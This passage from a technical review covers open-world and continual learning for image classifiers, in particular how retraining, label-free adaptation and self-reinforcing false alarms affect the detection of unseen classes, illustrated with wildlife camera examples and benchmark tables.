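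PLDA carries out the first and third of the group's tasks, but a person or another agent has to do the second by supplying every label. Kaymak and colleagues still call the process autonomous because no engineer has to start a new round of training. They leave labelling by a vision-language model to future work. *MAND* (2026), a paper on recognising activities in first-person recordings, notes that the earlier methods it reviews learn from images alone, although a deployed system may also have other kinds of input to compare.

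## What further training does to the detector

PLDA and AnaNC keep their pretrained networks frozen once new classes start to arrive. A frozen network can't learn to separate two species whose features it confuses, so an operator who has collected enough labels may want to train it further. However, further training also changes the features and activations of the old classes. The system computes familiarity scores from these, so it can then mistake old classes for unseen ones.

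### How old classes come to look unfamiliar

A stored class mean describes the features the network produced when the system computed the mean. Further training changes the features the network produces for the same photograph, which researchers call feature drift, but the stored mean stays the same.

Small changes in many features can add up to a large change in distance. Suppose a known class has 64 normally distributed features, each with a variance of 1, and the threshold accepts 95% of its inputs. If training shifts every feature by five-eighths of a standard deviation, the class moves five units from its stored mean. The expected squared distance to that mean rises from 64 to 89, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 62%. Drift can also move an unseen class closer to an outdated mean, which causes false acceptances. The system can recompute its means after each round of training,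 but only for classes whose old images it has kept.

Softmax scores need no stored means, but they change too. When the network trains on an example of class $y$, the gradient of the usual loss $L$ with respect to the activation $a_c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c} = p_c - \mathbf 1[c = y]$$

The gradient is positive for every class other than $y$, so the training step lowers the activations of those classes. If all the training images come from new classes, every step lowers the old classes' activations.

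Suppose a network with ten classes gives a photograph of a warthog an activation of 6 for "warthog" and 0 for the other nine. The largest softmax score is 0.98. After training on ten new classes, the activation for "warthog" falls to 4, and each new class has an activation of 1. The network still classifies the photograph correctly, but the score is now 0.60, so a threshold of 0.9 would flag it as an unseen class.

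The operator could set a new threshold after each round of training. Udayangani and colleagues suggest estimating it from the current training data or from a small held-out set. The current data contain only the newest classes, which tend to have the highest scores. If the old classes score one standard deviation lower on average, a threshold that accepts 95% of inputs from the new classes raises false alarms on 26% of inputs from the old ones. The held-out set would therefore have to include old classes.

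### A benchmark of 462 combinations

Gupta and colleagues measured these effects on CIFAR-100, split into five, ten or twenty tasks. They trained ResNet-32, a small image network, from scratch on one task after another. They paired 15 methods for limiting forgetting with 14 detectors, for 210 combinations. Another 252 combinations added one of three training techniques meant to improve detection. They repeated everything with three different class orders.

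The table compares six methods that stored at most 2,000 images with a network that trained on all the data so far in every round. Accuracy covers all the classes learned so far and is averaged over the ten rounds. The detector uses the largest softmax score.

| Learning method | How it limits forgetting | Accuracy, ten tasks | AUROC, five tasks | AUROC, ten tasks | AUROC, twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
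| Cumulative training | Trains on all old and new data | 76.3% | 0.741 | 0.745 | 0.744 |
| BiC | Replays stored images and corrects the outputs for bias toward new classes | 62.0% | 0.680 | 0.647 | 0.627 |
| DynamicER | Adds new parts to the network for each task | 59.6% | 0.639 | 0.583 | 0.540 |
| iCaRL | Replays stored images and classifies by the nearest class mean | 57.7% | 0.677 | 0.628 | 0.561 |
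| ER-ACE | Replays stored images with a modified loss | 57.2% | 0.681 | 0.655 | 0.643 |
| Simple replay | Mixes stored images into the training data | 54.4% | 0.672 | 0.648 | 0.639 |
| LwF | Trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs | 45.6% | 0.654 | 0.613 | 0.567 |

When the same 100 classes were split into more tasks, the AUROC stayed about the same with cumulative training but fell with every other method. The decline therefore comes from training in sequence, not from the classes themselves. Retraining the network on a live stream whenever a new class has enough labels would involve even more rounds, each with fewer classes.

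Gupta and colleagues report that OpenCIL, an earlier and smaller benchmark, found that detection gets worse as the classifier's accuracy falls. Their own results show exceptions. DynamicER was 14 points more accurate than LwF on ten tasks, but its AUROC was lower. BiC was almost eight points more accurate than simple replay, but its AUROC was practically the same. Combining the most accurate learner with the detector that works best under cumulative training therefore doesn't always give the best pair.

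Simple scores based on the network's outputs were the most reliable across learning methods: the largest softmax score, the largest activation, the energy score and the entropy of the softmax scores, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax, which both rely on stored class statistics, did much worse in almost every combination.

Drift only partly explains the poor results with Mahalanobis distance. Plain Mahalanobis distance also did badly in Zhang and colleagues' harder offline CIFAR-100 test, which involved no further training. The benchmark also added statistics for each new task without recomputing the old ones, even where the learner had stored old images. Gupta and colleagues suggest using those images differently in future work. Mahalanobis distance did best with iCaRL, where its AUROC was 12 points higher than with cumulative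 training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training a network around class means may suit a detector that measures distances to those means.

### Training the network to detect

The three training techniques had very different effects. Outlier exposure trains the network to give low confidence to a separate collection of unfamiliar images, here 300,000 of them. On ten tasks, it raised BiC's AUROC from 0.647 to 0.721 but lowered its accuracy from 62.0% to 55.9%. It lowered iCaRL's accuracy from 57.7% to 24.9% and also made detection worse. DynamicER improved both accuracy and detection.

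PixMix, which mixes training images with pictures of fractals, was safer. Five of the six learners improved in both accuracy and AUROC on all three splits, while the sixth, ER-ACE, lost accuracy. The largest gain was for iCaRL on twenty tasks, at 7.6 points of accuracy and 0.051 AUROC. PixMix also improved Mahalanobis distance by 5 to 10 points. The third technique, LogitNorm, stops the network's confidence from rising just because all its activations get larger. LogitNorm improved simple replay by about two to four points on both measures but lowered BiC's accuracy by more than 20 points.

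These results come from one dataset of very small photographs and a network without pretraining. In the tests with these techniques, the best AUROC for a sequential learner was only 0.741, which simple replay with outlier exposure reached on five tasks. Cumulative training without outlier exposure had the same AUROC.

### Why distances work when the features stay fixed

PLDA uses Mahalanobis distance successfully, but under different conditions from the benchmark's. Its network is frozen, so its stored means stay valid. It also starts with features from a large pretrained network, which Gupta and colleagues did not use.

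A network can also keep learning while protecting the weights that old classes depend on. Hard attention to the task, or HAT, gives every unit of the network a value $a$ close to 1 if an earlier task needs it and close to 0 otherwise. When a later task trains the weight $w_{ij}$ between units $i$ and $j$, HAT scales the change:

$$\nabla w'_{ij} = \big(1 - \min(a_i, a_j)\big)\,\nabla w_{ij}$$

The weight between two units hardly changes if earlier tasks use both units, but a new task can still adjust it if they use only one. Each task's mask switches off the units that task doesn't use, so the network can reproduce the features it had when it learned the task. Gupta and colleagues name two methods that combine HAT with Mahalanobis distance: MORE, and the one in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

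Each task protected this way uses up some of the network's units, and once all of them are in use, the network has to grow before it can learn anything new. Because inputs arrive without task labels, the system also has to process each one once with every task's mask. If every new animal on a camera stream became its own task, 50 new animals would add 50 passes per photograph.

### The bias toward recent classes

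Freezing the main network doesn't remove the problem if the system keeps training other parts. Udayangani and colleagues studied a system built on a pretrained vision transformer with frozen weights. For each task, the system learns a few extra vectors, called prompts, that adapt the transformer to that task. It also keeps training the final classifier and stores no old images.

After this system was trained on ImageNet-R, its detection was tested separately for each earlier task, with only that task's classes treated as known. FPR95 was much higher for the oldest tasks than for the newest. Inputs from the old classes had lower scores, so accepting 95% of them required a lower threshold, which also let in more inputs from unseen classes.

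The classifier in this experiment was a variant of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, in which learned curves replace fixed activation functions. It passes each feature through bell-shaped functions with evenly spaced centres, and learns a weight for each function and class. Training on a new class mainly changes the weights of the functions that respond to it, so it is less likely to overwrite the others. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, replacing an ordinary linear classifier with the KAN raised final accuracy by about eight to fourteen points. Detection improved less consistently.

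To reduce the bias, Udayangani and colleagues made the functions narrower for older tasks. In their version, TA-KAN, an input assigned to task $t$ gets the responses

$$\phi_i(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{(z-c_i)^2}{2(\alpha_t s)^2}\right), \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \frac{t-1}{N-1}\,(1-\alpha_{\min})$$

Here $s$ is the spacing between the centres and $N$ is the total number of tasks. With five tasks and $\alpha_{\min} = 0.5$, the widths from the oldest task to the newest are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1 times the spacing. One spacing from its centre, a function's value is 0.14 for the oldest task and 0.61 for the newest. An unseen input close to an old class is therefore easier to distinguish from that class.

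Each image comes with a task label during training, but at test time the system has to infer the task. For each task, it has learned several vectors called keys, which training moves closer to the features of that task's images. The system finds the key most similar to the input and uses the width for that key's task. An unseen bird therefore gets the width for the task it resembles most.

The keys also help with the familiarity score. If $\Gamma(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the input's features and the closest key, the guided score is

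$$s_{\text{guided}}(x) = \max_c p_c \cdot \frac{1+\Gamma(x)}{2}$$

An input with a softmax score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.81, but if the similarity is 0.2, it scores only 0.54. An input therefore has to resemble both a known class and a known task to score highly. Unlike a nearest-neighbour score, this score requires only the keys, not old images.

### Results on birds and artistic images

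The table gives FPR95 on CUB-200 in the final detection test, before the system learns the last task. Lower is better.

| Classifier | Familiarity score | Five tasks | Ten tasks | Twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Largest softmax score | 66.2% | 71.9% | 67.9% |
| KAN | Largest softmax score | 59.7% | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| KAN | Guided softmax score | 54.6% | 63.2% | 57.5% |
| KAN | Largest activation | 54.2% | 57.0% | 59.7% |
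| TA-KAN | Largest softmax score | 52.1% | 70.6% | 51.4% |
| TA-KAN | Guided softmax score | 48.7% | 68.3% | 50.5% |

On five tasks, TA-KAN with the guided score reduced FPR95 from 59.7% to 48.7%, while final accuracy fell only from 81.6% to 80.9%. But the system still accepts almost half of the images of unseen birds as known species. In a stream of 10,000 images with 1% unseen, it would flag about 51 of the 100 unseen images and wrongly flag 495 known ones, so about 9% of its flags would be correct.

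The gain was also larger on the final test than on the earlier ones. FPR95 fell by about eleven points on the final test, but its average over all the detection tests in the five-task sequence fell by about five, from 53.8% to 48.5%.

On ten tasks, the plain KAN did better than TA-KAN when both used the guided score. The plain KAN did better still with its largest activation as the score, reaching an FPR95 of 57.0%. On five tasks, this change of score gave about half of the full method's improvement. An operator should therefore try different scores on an existing classifier before replacing it.

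Udayangani and colleagues also tested whether narrow functions alone would be enough. Using the narrow width for every task gave an average FPR95 of 60.1% across the three splits, compared with 63.5% for the plain KAN and 58.0% for TA-KAN without guidance. Average accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.1%, whereas TA-KAN kept it at 78.0%. Letting the network learn the widths gave an FPR95 of 64.7%, slightly worse than the plain KAN. The researchers suspect the learned widths fit the known classes too closely.

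The gains on ImageNet-R were much smaller. With five, ten and twenty tasks, the full method's FPR95 was 2.8, 3.1 and 1.4 points lower than the plain KAN's. The plain KAN's standard deviations over three runs with different class orders were 1.3, 3.1 and 7.8 points, so the differences on ten and twenty tasks may be due to chance. The paper attributes the smaller gains to the variety within each class, which may include cartoons, sketches and origami. Narrow functions respond less well to such varied images.

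A simpler remedy is to correct the outputs directly. In 2022, He and Zhu proposed a correction that compensates for differences in the size of the classifier's weights for each class. When Udayangani and colleagues applied it to the plain KAN, FPR95 on CUB-200 was 58.0% on five tasks, 67.9% on ten and 60.7% on twenty. The corrected KAN was slightly better than their full method on ten tasks and clearly worse on five and twenty.

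Classifying by the nearest class mean had the opposite strengths. On twenty tasks, it reached the highest final accuracy of any classifier tested, 81.4% compared with 75.7% for TA-KAN, but it accepted 76.4% of the unseen birds as known (FPR95).

TA-KAN needs to know the total number of tasks, $N$, in advance to calculate the widths, but nobody knows this number on a stream. Udayangani and colleagues propose giving any tasks beyond the planned $N$ the full width of 1. The method would then no longer treat the older of these extra tasks differently from the newer ones.

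### Why learning new classes depends on detection

Detection and learning are also connected in theory. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, proved the result that Liu's group cites when it treats detection as part of learning. They split the system's answer into a choice of task and a choice of class within that task. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs belonging to task $k$ and $X_{k,j}$ the subset belonging to its class $j$, then

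$$P(x \in X_{k,j}) = P(x \in X_{k,j} \mid x \in X_k)\; P(x \in X_k)$$

The first factor is within-task prediction and the second is task identification. If the system gives the right class a probability of 0.9 within its task, and the right task a probability of 0.6, the right class gets 0.54 overall. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the system's loss equals the within-task prediction loss plus the task identification loss.

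They then show that identifying the task is closely related to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Each task has a detector that estimates the probability $P'_k$ that an input belongs to that task. A good task identifier provides good detectors, because each detector can use the identifier's probability for its own task. The right task's detector then has the same loss as the identifier. Any other task's detector correctly rejects the input with a probability at least as high as the identifier's probability for the right task, so its loss can't be larger than the identifier's.

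In the other direction, a set of detectors gives a task identifier if their outputs are scaled to sum to one:

$$P(x \in X_k) = \frac{P'_k}{\sum_m P'_m}$$

If every detector has a small loss, so does the identifier, but this guarantee weakens as tasks accumulate because the detectors' errors add up. Suppose each detector gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. With ten tasks, the right task gets 0.99 and the other nine get 0.01 each, so the right task's scaled probability is 0.99/1.08, or 92%. With 100 tasks, it is 50%. A system that adds classes one at a time would need increasingly accurate detectors to keep the same guarantee.

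The proof assumes that no input belongs to two classes and that every input belongs to a class the system has learned, but it allows examples of one class to arrive in several batches. It applies to a trained model regardless of how the model learned its classes, so it doesn't show how to prevent forgetting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives a target for a learning method but no way to reach it.

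### Evidence for the theory

If the theory carries over to accuracy, improving the detectors should also improve classification. *Open-World Continual Learning*, which extends the 2022 paper, tested this by applying ODIN to 13 trained systems on ten-task CIFAR-100. ODIN adjusts a network's inputs and outputs without retraining it. The paper used AUROC to measure how well each system separated each task's classes from those of the other nine. AUROC and final accuracy rose together in six of the 13 systems and fell together in another six.

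LwF was the exception. Its AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.871, but its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. The researchers attribute this to LwF's strong bias toward recent tasks, which ODIN happened to reduce. AUROC doesn't measure this bias because it compares scores from only one task's detector at a time. If the newest task's outputs are all too large, each detector can still rank inputs well, but too many inputs will be assigned to the newest task.

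Adding CSI, a stronger detection method, to HAT had a much larger effect. CSI trains each task's part of the network to distinguish its classes from one another and from rotated copies of the same images. It raised the AUROC from 0.777 to 0.845 and final accuracy from 41.1% to 63.3%. Some of the accuracy gain came from better within-task prediction, since CSI also raised accuracy from 84.0% to 92.0% when the system was given each image's task.

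The two accuracies also show how much task identification improved. Any image that the system classifies correctly among all 100 classes is also classified correctly within its task. Of the images classified correctly within their task, the right class also scored higher than the classes of all other tasks for about 49% without CSI (41.1/84.0) and 69% with it. Most of the gain therefore came from task identification, as the theory would predict.

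### Rejecting other tasks and rejecting new classes

The detectors in the original theory have to reject only classes from other learned tasks. *Open-World Continual Learning* calls this closed-world detection, in contrast to open-world detection, which also covers classes the system has never learned. Good class-incremental accuracy implies good closed-world detection but not good open-world detection.

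Suppose a system has learned to recognize antelopes in one task and birds in another. It could separate the two tasks perfectly by checking for feathers. A leopard has no feathers, so the system would confidently assign it to the antelope task. Measuring its accuracy on antelopes and birds would not reveal this error.

To cover unseen classes, the extended theory adds a further possible answer, "none of the learned tasks". The system calculates its probability from the detectors:

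$$P(\text{unseen}) = \frac{\prod_k (1-P'_k)}{\sum_k P'_k + \prod_k (1-P'_k)}$$

If three detectors each give an input a 5% probability of belonging to their task, the probability that it is unseen is 85%. With 30 such detectors, it is 13%. The theorem guarantees a good result if every detector is also accurate on unseen inputs, but it doesn't show that training on known classes can produce such detectors. The impossibility results of Fang and colleagues still apply.

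Open-world detection also appears to be much harder. Kim and colleagues measured a closed-world AUROC of 0.879 for BiC on ten-task CIFAR-100. Gupta and colleagues measured 0.647 for BiC in their benchmark, where the detector used the largest softmax score and had to reject classes from later tasks. The two studies used different networks, so the gap doesn't come only from the switch to open-world detection.

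Closed-world detectors can use information that isn't available for unseen classes. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that ordinary detectors are a poor choice for task identification because they don't use the information the system has about its other tasks. Their method uses stored examples to compare how likely an input is under one task with how likely it is under the alternatives, but no such examples exist for an animal that nobody has labelled.

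H2ST (2025) also deals mainly with task identification. Gupta and colleagues describe it as a series of statistical tests that avoid the need to choose a threshold. According to Udayangani and colleagues, it keeps a separate model for each task and trains its tests on stored examples, so an operator would still have to keep old data.

MORE, the main method in *Open-World Continual Learning*, also uses stored images to prepare for unseen classes. Each task has its own classifier with an extra output for "none of these classes", which is trained on images from other tasks. After learning a new task, the system can also retrain the earlier classifiers to reject the new classes. MORE multiplies the softmax scores by the inverse of the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and HAT keeps this distance valid.

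MORE had the highest accuracy, 71.6%, and the highest AUROC, 0.822, in a comparison with 13 other methods, all using the network pretrained on 611 ImageNet classes. These are averages over five splits of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with classes from later tasks as the unseen ones. Among the other methods, accuracy was again a poor guide to detection. DER++, which replays stored images while it continues to update shared weights, had an accuracy of 66.9% and an AUROC of 0.781, while HAT had a lower accuracy, 62.7%, but a higher AUROC, 0.805.

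MORE also needed few stored images. Halving the memory lowered its accuracy only from 71.6% to 71.4%, but lowered DER++'s from 66.9% to 62.2%. MORE uses the stored images mainly as examples of what a task should reject, whereas DER++ uses them to remember old classes.

All of these systems received a full set of labelled images for each new class, such as 500 per class for CIFAR-100. *Open-World Continual Learning* explicitly leaves out choosing a threshold and collecting labels from people, because people would supply too few examples to train the system. An operator could use a frozen network with class means while labels are scarce, then retrain it once there are enough. After each retraining, the system would need a new threshold and new means for all its classes, so it would have to store some images of every old class.

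## Updating the detector without labels

Every method in the last section learned new classes from labelled examples. If nobody answers the label requests, a system can still group its flagged inputs into candidate classes or use them as examples of what unseen inputs look like. Either way, it learns only from its own guesses, or pseudo-labels, whereas CONCLAD combined pseudo-labels with a person's answers.

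### Buffers and clusters

Researchers have tried the first approach since at least 2007, when the OLINDDA algorithm appeared. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), OLINDDA stores unfamiliar inputs in a short-term memory and periodically clusters them. It then merges each cluster with a similar existing one or adds it to the model as a new one.

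Faria and colleagues introduced MINAS, a later algorithm of this kind, in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the system summarises each known class as a set of small clusters, each with a centre and a radius.
2. An input that falls inside one of these clusters gets that cluster's class. Any other input goes into a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds enough inputs, the system clusters them.
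4. It ignores clusters that have too few members or are too spread out.
5. For each remaining cluster, it measures the distance from the new centre to the nearest existing one. According to *DenDrift* (2021), a short distance indicates drift, meaning that a known class has changed, and a long one indicates a new class.
6. It adds the cluster to the model, either under the existing class or as a new, numbered one.

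Suppose the nearest warthog cluster has its centre at (0,0) and the cut-off distance is 3. A dense group of buffered photographs around (5,4) is 6.4 units away, so it becomes a new class. A group around (2,1) is only 2.2 units away, so the system adds it to "warthog". If the second group shows bushpigs, which resemble warthogs, the system has learned to label bushpigs as warthogs.

Rare classes may never form a cluster. With 20 wild dogs among Gorongosa's roughly 133,000 flagged photographs, a buffer of 1,000 would contain 0.15 wild dogs on average. They could form a cluster only if they arrived close together.

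ECSMiner, another widely used algorithm, also clusters a buffer but tests for new classes differently. It compares distances between known and unknown examples with a measure called q-NSC (Komorniczak, 2026, *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*). An input counts as evidence for a new class if it lies closer to its neighbours in the buffer than to the nearest examples of any known class.

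These algorithms have to store the features of every buffered input. Komorniczak's own method, OWADD, stores only one number per input, the error an autoencoder makes when it compresses and reconstructs that input. OWADD keeps two copies of the autoencoder. One retrains whenever the stream's distribution shifts. The other detects new classes and needs someone to confirm a new class before it changes, which protects it from its own mistakes. Two new classes can have the same reconstruction error, so the error alone can't separate them. Komorniczak found OWADD competitive with existing methods on synthetic streams.

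### SENCForest

*Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes* (Mu, Ting and Zhou, 2016) points out that ECSMiner can update its models only if true labels eventually arrive. The paper's algorithm, SENCForest, needs no labels after deployment. It uses a set of trees that split the feature space at random until each training example is nearly alone. Unusual examples take fewer splits to isolate, so a short path through a tree indicates an unfamiliar input.

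A short path alone doesn't distinguish an odd-looking warthog from a new species, so SENCForest draws a ball around the training examples in each region with short paths. The ball is centred on the examples' average and reaches the farthest one. If that example is 2 units from the centre, an input 1.5 units away counts as an unusual member of a known class and the tree classifies it, while an input 4 units away counts as a member of a new class. The system combines all the trees' results and puts inputs from apparently new classes into a buffer.

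When the buffer is full, the system adds the buffered inputs to the existing trees and grows new branches wherever a leaf holds too many. This update doesn't require the original training set. The system also removes parts of the model for classes that no longer appear.

MINAS checks whether buffered inputs form a dense, separate group, but SENCForest starts its update as soon as the buffer is full. In the earlier example, 95 of 590 flags were correct. At that rate, a buffer of 300 would hold about 48 inputs from new classes and 252 from known ones, so the "new class" would consist mostly of known animals. SENCForest therefore depends on its balls to keep the false alarm rate low.

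### AUTO

The second approach updates the detector without trying to form classes. *AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) retrains part of the network during deployment, using inputs from the stream that probably belong to unseen classes as outliers. Unlike ordinary outlier exposure, this needs no separate collection of unfamiliar images.

AUTO selects inputs by their largest softmax score. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this score over the training images. In most of the experiments, it treats inputs scoring above $\mu$ as known and those scoring below $\mu - 3\sigma$ as unseen, and does not learn from those in between. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, $\mu$ was 0.998 and $\sigma$ was 0.011, so the initial lower limit was about 0.964. Training on outliers tends to lower all scores, so AUTO gradually moves this limit down towards the average score of the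 inputs it has selected as unseen.

For each input selected as unseen, the system makes two training steps that minimise

$$L = L_{\text{known}} + L_{\text{unseen}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{consistency}}$$

$L_{\text{unseen}}$ pushes the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes for the selected input. The other two terms are safeguards. $L_{\text{known}}$ trains the network on a memory bank with one image per known class. The system replaces these images with confidently classified ones from the stream. $L_{\text{consistency}}$ penalises the network for assigning the input to a different class than the original network did. AUTO changes only the last block of feature layers, because retraining everything lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 64.6%.

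With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, AUTO cut the average FPR95 on six collections from 82.7% for the ordinary energy score to 11.9%. Accuracy on known classes was 77.9%. Without the memory bank or the consistency term, FPR95 was 60.3% and accuracy fell to 65.9%. Adding only the memory bank gave 12.5% and 77.6%, so the memory bank was essential and the consistency term contributed little.

Half of the inputs in these tests were unseen. The researchers also varied this share for two of the collections:

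| Share of unseen inputs | FPR95 on textures | FPR95 on scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 78.6% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 77.8% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 23.5% | 42.1% |

With 10% unseen inputs, AUTO barely improved detection of scenes. On a stream with 1% unseen inputs, it would have fewer useful examples, and more of the inputs it treats as outliers would, proportionally, belong to known classes.

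### Storing examples instead of retraining

Retraining takes time and can damage the classifier. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, leave the network unchanged and store the features of likely unseen inputs in a dictionary. The familiarity score is

$$s(x) = \text{sim}_{\text{known}}(x) - \text{sim}_{\text{stored}}(x)$$

The first term is the input's cosine similarity to its $K$-th most similar known example, and the second is its similarity to the fifth most similar entry in the dictionary. Once the fixed-size dictionary is full, a new input replaces the entry most similar to the known classes, but only if the new input is less similar to them. To avoid unstable scores at the start, the system fills part of the dictionary with uninformative crops of training images.

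With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, OODD reduced FPR95 on far unseen classes to 24.7%, from 53.7% for the ordinary nearest-neighbour score. On near unseen classes, FPR95 fell only from 61.2% to 57.0%, and in the 1,000-class ImageNet test it rose slightly on near classes, from 70.9% to 71.4%. On a stream that switched between textures, scenes and house numbers, OODD's average FPR95 was 36% to 38%, depending on the order, compared with 55% without the dictionary. When the dictionary was very large, known inputs accumulated in it and detection got worse.

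*TTL* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language models. It learns textual descriptions of unseen inputs from the unlabelled stream and stores them in a bank. Some of the inputs it learns from are inevitably wrong, so it also purifies the learned descriptions.

Doorenbos and colleagues' system relabels all its inputs at every step and combines two detectors. The first, which works with few examples, compares an input's distance from known inputs with its distance from those labelled unseen. The second is a neural network trained to separate the two groups, and the system gives it more weight as the group labelled unseen grows. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and 10% unseen inputs, the AUROC averaged over time was 0.901, compared with 0.783 for a Mahalanobis detector that never adapted. With 5% unseen inputs, the gain over that detector was 0.025 when the unseen images came from Tiny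 ImageNet and 0.091 when they were textures.

### When known classes look different

All of these detectors treat an unfamiliar appearance as evidence of an unseen class. Many methods that adapt classifiers during deployment instead assume that the input still belongs to a known class. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) explains that one common technique makes the network more confident about each input, on the assumption that a change in appearance has lowered its confidence without changing its predicted class.

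Yang, Liang and colleagues compared AUTO with Tent, a method of this second kind. When they corrupted the known CIFAR-100 images, for example with noise or blur, the network's accuracy was 20.5% without adaptation. Tent raised it to 59.5%, while AUTO left it almost unchanged at 19.9%. AUTO's AUROC for separating the corrupted images from unseen scenes was 0.032, compared with 0.543 without adaptation, which means it scored almost every corrupted known image as less familiar than an unseen scene. But when the known images were clean and the stream also contained unseen scenes, Tent lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 67.0% because it adapted to the scenes as if they belonged to the known classes.

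*Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection* describes a method for detecting unseen classes while the known classes keep changing in appearance, as when a self-driving car passes from daylight into fog. Before deployment, Wu, Lu and colleagues train the network on a series of gradual changes so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. During deployment, the feature extractor stays fixed. At each step, the system adjusts a small adapter and the classifier so that the outputs for 100 new, unlabelled images match those for the original training data. It also generates artificial outliers at the edges of the known classes and trains the classifier to recognise them.

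On CIFAR-10 images with changing corruptions, the method raised accuracy from 38.5% without adaptation to 64.1%. The AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.664 for the best alternative, but the FPR95 was still 85.9%. The method assumes that all 100 images belong to known classes. If some showed an unseen animal, the system would adapt to make that animal look like a known class too.

### Groups without names

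Category discovery combines grouping with modern image features. A network first learns from labelled examples of the known classes, then sorts unlabelled images into known classes and new groups. Continual category discovery repeats this as further batches arrive. On-the-fly discovery has to assign each input to a group immediately, without waiting for a batch.

A simple way to group inputs without labels is to turn the signs of a few learned features into a binary code and put inputs with the same code together. Twelve features give 4,096 possible groups, so the method doesn't require the number of classes in advance. But if one feature of a wild dog photograph is close to zero, a small change in the light can flip its sign and put the next photograph of the same animal in a different group.

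The output is a number, such as "group 17". Researchers usually evaluate such methods by using the true labels to find the best match between groups and classes. An operator without those labels can't tell whether group 17 is a species, half of one, or photographs from one badly placed camera. One label could be enough to name a good group, but checking that the group is pure takes several. If 20% of its members belong to another class, five members chosen at random will all belong to the main class about a third of the time.

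### How false alarms reinforce themselves

When a detector learns from its own flags, one wrong flag can lead to many more. Suppose it uses a simplified version of OODD's score, which is an input's similarity to the nearest known example minus its similarity to the nearest stored "unseen" example. The detector flags every input that scores below 0.35 and stores it as "unseen".

A dark photograph of a warthog arrives, with a similarity of 0.64 to the known examples and 0.30 to the stored ones. It scores 0.34, so the system wrongly flags it as unseen and stores it. The table shows how storing it changes the scores of the next two photographs.

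| Next photograph | Similarity to known examples | Similarity to stored examples, before and after the mistake | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another dark warthog | 0.70 | 0.30, then 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| A leopard | 0.45 | 0.30, then 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Without the mistake, the system would have accepted the second warthog. Now it flags and stores that one too, which will lower the scores of other dark warthogs. The leopard also looks more familiar than the warthog, so no threshold could separate them correctly.

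Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out when this process runs out of control. Let $\rho$ be the share of the stored "unseen" inputs that are really known. In the experiments, the share of mistakes among newly stored inputs was almost exactly a straight line:

$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho$$

Here $a$ is the share of mistakes when the store is clean, and $b$ measures how strongly old mistakes cause new ones. If $b$ is below 1, the share of the store that is wrong settles at $\rho = a/(1-b)$, or at 1 if that is smaller. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.5$, that share would be 10%. The measured values of $a$ and $b$ were about 0.05 and 0.945, which gives 91%.

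The experiments used saved features from 96 combinations of networks and datasets. Unseen inputs made up at most 10% of the stream and arrived in bursts. Adapting the detector lowered its AUROC by 0.163 on average, or by 0.114 in a repetition with new random seeds, and over 90% of the inputs it stored as unseen were known. Contamination was worst when unseen inputs were rarest, because the detector stored a fixed share of every batch. If it has to store 10% of a batch of 64 and the batch contains no unseen inputs, it stores seven known ones.

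The detector in these experiments is modelled on OODD but selects inputs to store differently. OODD selects them only by their similarity to known classes, before the dictionary affects the score. Mistakes in its dictionary can distort later flags but don't influence which inputs it stores next, so the measured collapse may not fully apply to OODD.

### Safeguards and a few true labels

Balachandran tested a safeguard based on the same separation. The system compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of known inputs and never with its own store. In the main setting, it stores only candidates that look less familiar than about 99.4% of the reserve. This kept mistakes to at most 11.1% of the store in the main experiments, even when unseen inputs were rare.

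However, the safe detector was no better than one that never adapted. It ranks inputs by the original score, so its AUROC is the same by design, and using the store to flag more inputs caught no more unseen ones in the median case. The safeguard also requires a reserve that resembles the current known inputs. If known animals such as warthogs start to look different, they can still enter the store as unseen.

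A change in known inputs also makes fixed thresholds unreliable. Thresholds set on training data to give a 10% false alarm rate produced 19.4% on test data. Balachandran's second method, CDC, sets the threshold using the unlabelled stream, allowing for any unseen inputs in it. Where the change was large enough to matter, CDC reduced the average false alarm rate to 4.2% but caught only about two thirds as many unseen inputs as an ideal threshold would.

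No method without labels can avoid this trade-off in the worst case. Suppose the limit on false alarms is 10%, and 145 of 1,000 inputs have scores in a range that used to contain only 10% of known inputs. One explanation is that all 1,000 inputs are known and their appearance has changed. Another is that 50 are unseen and the other 950 are known and unchanged, with 95 of them scoring in that range. If the 50 unseen inputs have the same distribution of scores as those 95, the detector can't distinguish the two cases. To stay within the limit in the first case, it can flag only 100 of the 145 inputs. In the second case, it would catch only about 69% of the unseen inputs.

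A few labels can distinguish the two cases. If 50 of the 145 unusual inputs belong to unseen classes, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones all belong to known classes is about 1.5%. Ten labels would therefore nearly always show that new classes are present, although guaranteeing a low false acceptance rate takes many more.

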